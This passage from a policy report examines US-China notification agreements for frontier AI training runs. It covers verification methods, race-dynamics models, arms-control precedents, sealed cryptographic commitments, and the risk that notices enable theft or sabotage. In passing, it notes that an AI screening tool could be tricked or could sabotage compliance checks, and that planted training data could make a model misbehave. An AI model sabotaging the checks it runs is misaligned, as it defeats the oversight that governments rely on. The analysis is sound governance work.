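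These rules help a home government learn what its own companies are doing. They would probably not protect an American engineer who told Beijing about an undeclared training run, and the engineer might well be prosecuted. A treaty could name an international office where staff in either country could safely report a missing notice. Both governments would have to change their secrecy laws for this, and it is hard to imagine China allowing it soon.

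Intelligence agencies are the one outside source that might answer all three questions early. IFP wants American agencies to collect more on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers and the laboratories' computer systems, and to warn when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk. If they learned that a laboratory had finished a dangerous model, officials would know that a notice was overdue. But asking Beijing about the notice could reveal the source. It could also look like an admission that American spies had broken into a Chinese company, at a time when both countries worry about stolen models.

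A government is therefore more likely to ask about something it can discuss openly. The longer text of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence and easier to share. An official could ask why a particular site had doubled its power use without revealing any intelligence sources.

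### What cooperation adds

Governments could learn far more if the country they are watching cooperated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system close to notification, in which a developer would tell its home government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company providing the chips would check that the developer had done so before giving it access. This adds an outside check when the developer rents chips, but a company that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to carry it out.

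Scher and Thiergart discuss three things that governments might want to verify, starting with where the AI chips are. If allowed in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the declared chips and installing cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that they also check the design of data centres, as nuclear inspectors do with plants, to help ensure that no hidden room contains extra chips. Chips could also prove their location remotely by how quickly they answer servers around the world, but this method needs better protection against tampering.

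The second is whether known chips are being used for a large training run. The operator would keep a log of the chips' work, and a verifier would rerun samples of it in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed takes about 70 million. The operator must therefore account for at least 146 million chip-hours, or 68%. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that rises to 97%. Lower thresholds, which better algorithms make more attractive, need much more complete records.

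Scher and Thiergart also like the idea of limiting how much data can leave a small group of chips. Training across many groups requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers take up very little. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could therefore still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Because this limit would prevent some training rather than reveal it, it suits a ban better than a duty to notify.

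Their third question is whether the model being tested is the real one. Some Nvidia chips can run agreed tests on a model inside a protected part of the hardware, so that testers see only the results. The protection may not withstand a determined government, and even a secure test can be uninformative if its questions are poor.

Most of these methods need years of development. IFP found in 2026 that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification. Experts consulted for the UN board disagreed about whether special hardware could ever satisfy rival states, ranging from those who thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to those who thought it impossible.

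Power meters may be the most promising of the simpler tools. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electricity going into a single Nvidia chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five seconds of data, they could tell model training apart from model serving and other computing with 97% accuracy. But they needed a probe on the hardware, which few governments would let a rival attach.

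Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, place a power meter where electricity enters the site. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving customers does not produce this rhythm because requests come and go at different times. The rhythm drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track such changes.

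In simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1% of the time. If officials initially thought there was a 20% chance of an undeclared run, an alarm would raise their estimate to 96%, and the absence of one would lower it to 1%. Satellite pictures and electricity bills provide much weaker evidence. An operator could try to disguise the pattern, but the best disguise the researchers tested escaped detection over a day in only 13% of runs, and in small experiments it nearly doubled the computation needed.

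The method may work less well in real data centres. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings because they had no measurements from a large site, and they built the model of customer traffic themselves. Some harmless work, such as processing large batches of requests, also makes power use rise and fall regularly. If this raised the false alarm rate to 10%, an alarm would lift the 20% belief to only 71%. The meter also cannot measure the size of a run, so it might trigger alarms for small runs that need no notice.

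*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time answering questions, as it does for customers. A meter that detects only pre-training would miss part of what makes a new model stronger.

How much checking governments need depends on what they promise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban large training runs altogether. It would allow more than 16 H100s or their equivalent only in monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. A notification agreement can still work despite some cheating, so governments could start with declared lists of sites and a few meters, though even that is much more than the messages they promised each other in September.

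### Assessors inside the companies

People who already work inside the developers could check what satellite images don't show. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

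OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor with this access might know that a training run has started, see early test results and hear about a model that the company never releases, none of which a satellite can detect. But whether an assessor learns of a given run depends on the access the company grants, and the scope of OpenAI's agreements could leave out work that a foreign government cares about. Redactions can also hide the evidence behind a finding, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

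Foreign governments can read whatever the assessors publish, but it may come too late to replace a notice. METR's review of Anthropic's models from mid-July appeared on 5 November, more than three months later. A review published that late can still show that a notice was missing or wrong, but it cannot give timely warning about a model in use.

Neither company has announced a way for assessors to report directly to a foreign government. An assessor who sent unpublished findings to Beijing would probably break a confidentiality agreement and might break the law. Companies would also find it hard to let assessors in if they thought that everything the assessors saw could end up with a rival.

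The home government could pass on the findings instead. Washington could attach to each notice a short statement from METR that its staff had seen the company's records and that the date and ability listed in the notice were correct. The records would stay in the company. Because METR could refuse to sign, American officials would have a reason to be accurate.

Beijing might not trust METR, an American organisation that depends on an American company for access. METR's statement would still be more credible than the government's word alone, because METR publishes its disagreements with companies and would damage its reputation by signing something false. China would presumably have to offer an equivalent, and it is unclear who could inspect DeepSeek or Alibaba independently enough to convince Washington. IFP describes a more distant possibility, in which an AI system that both sides trusted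 would examine a company's files, report only whether the company had kept to an agreement, and then have its memory erased. Neither side could be able to secretly influence that system, and IFP does not consider the technology mature.

For now, companies could let assessors publish, without redaction or delay, the date on which a model first met the condition for a notice. A foreign government could then compare that date with the message it had received, even if the company kept everything else about the model secret.

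## What a notice reveals about a country's progress

A more detailed notice is easier for governments to check and more useful to them, but each detail also helps a rival work out how far ahead the sender is and how its companies operate.

### What each detail would show a rival

Belfield lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before a frontier training run, and considers which should be public and which only the home government should see. The last column below adds suggestions for what the home government could safely pass on to a rival.

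| Detail | What a rival could infer | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | When the model will be ready, and roughly when it will be released | The start, within a window of two weeks |
| Compute | Cost and approximate strength | A wide band |
| Training data | Which skills the company wants, and where it gets scarce data | At most, whether there is much biological data |
| Expected capability | How far ahead the company expects to be | Only abilities on an agreed list |
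| Monitoring during training | Which problems the company can and cannot detect | Nothing |
| Site, owner, power source and capacity | Which cluster to watch or attack | A yearly list of sites, not linked to runs |
| Security measures | Weak points | Nothing |
| Evaluators, and the time and resources they get | The gap between the end of training and release | Names only |

Some details reveal more together than separately. Suppose a notice gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP over 58 days, and the rival knows from other sources that the site has 100,000 H100 chips. The rival can then calculate that the company gets 40% of peak speed from its chips, which is a valuable engineering secret. If the rival has only satellite pictures and could be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of 1.4, it can only place the figure between 29% and 56%.

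Belfield sees an advantage in reporting compute, duration, dataset size and expected capability together. The four should roughly fit, so a government can question a company whose figures do not. A rival that saw the figures could use the same check to detect better algorithms. If a company expected to need 10^26 FLOP for a capability that had previously taken 6 × 10^26, the rival would learn that someone had found a way to use a sixth of the compute.

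Belfield's list does not include pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It would be among the most revealing figures to add because, according to Kaplan, researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

Training data is sensitive for other reasons. Belfield notes that a company may have data its competitors don't know about, and that a description of its training data could help copyright holders sue. A rival government would care more about biological data, which could point to weapons work as well as medicine. A notice that a run used no biological data would be reassuring, but the rival could not check it.

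Belfield would let companies tell the public that their security is sufficient and give the details only to the home government. He doubts that companies would mind naming their evaluators, since they usually do so after training. But he would also have them state how many weeks the evaluators will get. A rival could add that to the end date of training to estimate when the model will come out.

A series of notices would reveal more than a single one. Daley warns that even narrow reports about chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from old notices in a few years, with better AI to analyse them. Outsiders already draw inferences from limited information. Within a day of Kaplan's post on Anthropic's training compute, commenters on backslashN's thread were working out which models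 had used less than 10^26 operations, although Kaplan had given no figure for any of them.

### Does knowing more make a race more dangerous?

A company might not mind a rival learning its progress if the rival then became more careful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, the rival usually becomes less careful. They model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, as follows:

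1. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
4. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with a probability of 70% and causes a disaster with a probability of 30%.

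A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's. Cutting precautions would slightly raise a team's chance of winning, but the added danger if it won would outweigh that gain.

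If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than its lead allowed, the other team could win by taking none.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
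|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The percentages are the chance of disaster. Public knowledge of the teams' progress removes the danger when one team is far ahead, but greatly increases it when the teams are close. On average, it raises the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, for example, the average risk is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if all capabilities are public. Having no information was always at least as safe as either alternative.

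That safest case is no longer available for AI. The paper compared it with AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Today's developers know a lot about their own abilities, so governments are choosing between the other two columns. In the first example, these are 33% and 42%, not a very large difference. The result also depends on the strong assumption that the highest score always wins.

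Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and let luck play a part. In their version, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the chance that the first one wins is

exp(*m* × *k*₁) ÷ [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

where *k* is each state's capability minus its safety. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20.

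In one model of a race between states, public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the two are equally risky at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, a state gains little by cutting corners, and states that can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. If capabilities are private, weak states keep taking risks because they fear they are behind.

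The paper's historical examples show both effects. In 1957, Sputnik revealed that Soviet space technology was closer to that of the United States than Washington had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But these cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

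It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is probably highly decisive when states expect rapid progress and understand how to achieve it. Developers can predict quite well what a larger training run will do, and AI that speeds up research could let a small lead grow. But Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better algorithms, so a developer that is behind could still win with a good idea. Daley points out that a reassuring disclosure could become destabilising if governments changed their view of how decisive the race is.

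The size of the lead also affects how careful the leader is likely to be. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If full precautions would delay a model by four months, a leader seven months ahead could take all of them and still finish first. If they would delay it by ten months, the leader in the Armstrong model with *e* = 1 would take only 70% of them. A notice showing that the lead had shrunk from seven months to two could therefore make the leader less careful, even if the rival had done nothing wrong.

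A larger lead does not always reduce risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technology, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile refrains from deploying it unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

Both race models assume that a state cannot increase its capability after it learns about its rival. That is fairly realistic for a single training run. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months. A rival that received a week's notice of a 58-day run could not build a new site before the run ended, and could only take chips from other work. Over several years it could build a great deal, so the models apply less well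 to a long series of notices.

Neither model includes agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that information might play a different role if states could make their own restraint depend on each other's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The models therefore leave out a benefit of notices, which are partly meant to build the trust that later agreements would need.

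### How much checking states can tolerate

A notice is more credible if the recipient can check it, but checking reveals things too. In Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, this is the main reason that states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. A deal has to satisfy two requirements:

- **Transparency.** The watching state must have a good enough chance of detecting cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile.
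- **Security.** The watching state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build more arms, than keep the deal.

No deal is possible if the transparency requirement calls for more monitoring than the security requirement allows. Suppose Washington would trust a deal only if it could detect at least 60% of undeclared runs, but any monitoring that caught more than 40% would also expose Chinese military programmes. The two governments could not agree, even if both wanted to. The model predicts that without the security problem, they could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because the watched state could allow more inspections.

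Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons, but that office also protected him from assassination. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Other scholars have argued that he wanted Iran to think he still had them, but Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation for lack of evidence.

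Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how to get around the problem. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The negotiators eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

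Daley calls for something similar in AI, which he names "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else and let the inspected country check what the system has collected. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

He also describes a possible cycle in which a country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain. Politicians in the rival country then demand more access before they will approve the deal, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI tools for analysing data make violations easier to detect, but also make each piece of data more revealing.

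Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms limits applies less strongly to notices. A state that hides a training run under a ban gains a model it had promised not to build. Under a notification rule it could have built the model anyway, so hiding the run gains it only surprise. A lower chance of detection may therefore be enough to deter it. But the security problem remains, because the data centres may also serve intelligence agencies and armed forces.

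### The case for revealing more

Secrecy can also make a race more dangerous, because a government that does not know its rival's progress may assume the worst. In the late 1950s the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

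Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of private information because Khrushchev, though he spoke publicly, never backed up his claims. They think credible disclosure of the real number might have prevented the build-up. The case for notices is therefore strongest when the recipient can check them. A government that exaggerated its AI progress to discourage a rival might provoke a build-up instead, as Khrushchev did.

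Albert Einstein made a similar point about the atomic bomb. He said he would not have urged the United States to build one if he had known Germany would fail to do so.

Another argument for openness is that a leader that knows it is far ahead has time to be careful, as in the second row of the Armstrong example. There is little sign of this in AI. Public estimates have put American companies months ahead, but the Associated Press reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow down, saying this would help China catch up. In the model's terms, he seems to think a slower leader would lose its lead, or that a Chinese success would be nearly as bad as a disaster. Information about the gap would not change either belief much.

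Much of what a notice would contain is already public. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second-quarter total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities.

Companies have also started to reveal more. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's pre-training loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. A notice that repeated any of this would reveal nothing new about Anthropic.

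But most of these disclosures are American. Reciprocal notices would reveal more new information about China than about the United States, so Washington has more to gain from them and Beijing has more to lose. Coe and Vaynman describe the same imbalance in the Cold War, when American officials thought their own openness put them at a disadvantage and pressed for inspections that Moscow resisted. This may be part of why Scott Bessent wants more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China would probably want something in return, such as notice of American internal deployments.

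### Ways to reveal less

A notice could give compute as a wide range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^26 would look the same as one of 9 × 10^26. The recipient would know that a large run was starting but not whether it was an ordinary one or the largest ever, which may be what it most wants to know.

If a notice gives compute only as a band, its other details must be equally vague, or the band is useless. A recipient that also knew the site and the dates could work out the compute by multiplying the site's chips by the length of the run. A rival could also estimate it by comparing the model's expected capability with that of earlier models.

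The compute shares that Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose are also broad figures, and the detailed logs behind them would stay private. They accept that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to show that a company has moved a third of its compute out of research, but not that it has started one extra run.

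A government could announce the start of a run immediately and give the exact compute and dates later. If American developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese developers, a seven-month delay would mean that Chinese developers learned these details at roughly the time they could match the model. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could by then repeat the run with about a third of the compute, so the original figure would be a less useful guide.

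Details sent after a delay would come too late to help anyone prepare, but they would let the recipient check whether the sender had been honest. A government that hid a large run could be caught within a year, while it might still care about its reputation. A delay would defeat the purpose of a notice about a stolen model or one out of control.

Requiring notice of every large run reveals less about a country's progress than requiring notice of only the unusually important ones. Under the narrower rule, each notice would be a sign that something important was happening. Suppose a country's companies start 30 large runs a year, and three of them are meant to produce a much stronger model. If the government announces only those three, a rival government knows which runs matter most. If it announces all 30, each has, from the rival's point of view, a 10% chance of being one of the three.

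A low compute threshold makes each notice less revealing. At 10^26 FLOP, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have needed no notice, so any notice about a Claude model would have shown that it was exceptionally large. At 10^25, the same notice would probably have stood out less. But a lower threshold also gives the recipient more notices to read, and the recipient cannot tell which run to prepare for. The missile launch agreement avoids this problem because recipients don't need to prepare for a test.

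**Sealed commitments.** Cryptography lets a government fix the contents of a notice now and reveal them later, in a way that shows it has not changed them. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash or to find two texts with the same one. A commitment could work like this:

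1. On 1 March, an American official writes "A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP will start on 8 March" and adds a long random number.
2. The official calculates the hash of the whole text and sends only the hash to Beijing.
3. On 1 October, the official sends the text and the random number.
4. Chinese officials calculate the hash themselves. If it matches the one they received in March, they know that Washington wrote this text by then.

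The 256-bit random number stops Beijing from guessing a notice's contents by trying every possibility. There might be 365 possible dates, 100 plausible compute figures and 20 sites, which makes 730,000 possible notices. Without the random number, a computer could hash them all in about a second and see which one matched.

A commitment shows when the sender wrote a text but not whether the text is true, so Beijing would still have to compare it with satellite pictures and release dates. Washington could also send several commitments with different contents and later open the most convenient one. The two governments could prevent this by each sending exactly one on the first day of every month and opening each one seven months later. In a month with no large run, a government would report in the sealed text that there had been none, so the timing of the messages would reveal nothing.

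Beijing learns nothing from a cryptographic commitment until Washington opens it, so a commitment alone cannot reassure or warn anyone. It works better as an addition to a vague notice. For example, Washington could announce a large training run in March, give the compute as a range, and attach a commitment to the exact figure.

Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let Washington prove that the sealed figure is, for example, below 10^27 without revealing the figure itself. Daley thinks a well-designed protocol can limit what a rival learns. But the proof covers only the number the official wrote down, and the official could have written a false one unless chips or meters generate the number in a way that operators can't tamper with.

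Two governments could send full details to a neutral body they both trust, which would tell each side only whether the other had kept its promises. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, each side might suspect the body of bias or fear that the other had infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. A store of every company's training plans would also be a valuable target for spies. They would have less to steal if the body held only sealed commitments and each government kept its own keys.

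*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using AI to screen code, experiment logs and documents for banned research. Human inspectors would see only findings relevant to compliance. The paper notes that inspectors would have to make sure that the screening happened every time, that nobody had tricked the AI, and that the AI was not sabotaging the checks. It also suggests placing full-time auditors inside selected organisations, as US regulators do at nuclear power plants.

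An organisation that withholds evidence is harder to believe. METR could not publish most of its best evidence on Anthropic's research speed, but it had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A neutral body should have the same right, so that recipients know how much they are taking on trust.

By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require its technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. That may suit a ban, where each government wants to judge for itself whether the other is cheating, but it would work badly for a notification agreement, because companies would know that a rival government would read whatever they gave the body.

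For training runs, the best compromise is probably an immediate notice giving a start window and a compute band, plus a sealed commitment to the run's details that the sender opens after seven months. The recipient would learn that a run was starting and could check the details later, but it would not learn how strong the model was until its own developers had a chance to catch up. The delay should change if the gap between the countries does.

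### Theft and sabotage

A notice could also help a rival attack the run or steal the model. A thief wants the weights when training is nearly finished, while a saboteur wants to act during the run. Suppose a spy agency has to watch ten possible sites for a year, which takes 120 site-months of surveillance. If a notice names one site and a two-month run, the agency needs only two site-months.

Belfield acknowledges that naming a cluster could increase the risk of a cyberattack. Even if a rival could find the cluster without a notice, the dates in the notice would still help an attacker. Details of the training data could also help, because someone who knew the sources could plant material designed to make the model misbehave.

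Giving notice to its home government may make a company safer. Belfield notes that government security agencies could use the information to protect the data and the cluster from spying or sabotage. Sending the same notice abroad can make the run less safe, so the home government should remove the site and the end date before passing it on.

Notices about capabilities carry a different risk. If Washington tells Beijing that an American company has a model that can find unknown software flaws, Chinese intelligence learns which company to break into. Leaving out the company's name would hide little, because there are so few frontier developers. A short delay would help more, because the company could tighten its security before the notice went out. The delay should have a fixed limit of, say, a week, so that a company could not use poor security as an excuse to avoid giving notice.

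The more governments receive a notice, the more likely it is to leak. If one country's foreign ministry has weak computer security, criminals might read the message before the intended recipients act on it. Alerts about a stolen model need to reach many countries, but details of a planned training run do not.

The parties could also promise not to use notices to plan attacks. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a partial precedent, because in it the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification, such as satellites. Interference with a satellite is often visible, but a company may never find out who stole its model, so the promise would depend mostly on self-interest. A government caught attacking an announced run could expect to receive no more notices, which would deter it only if it valued future notices more than the model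 it could steal.
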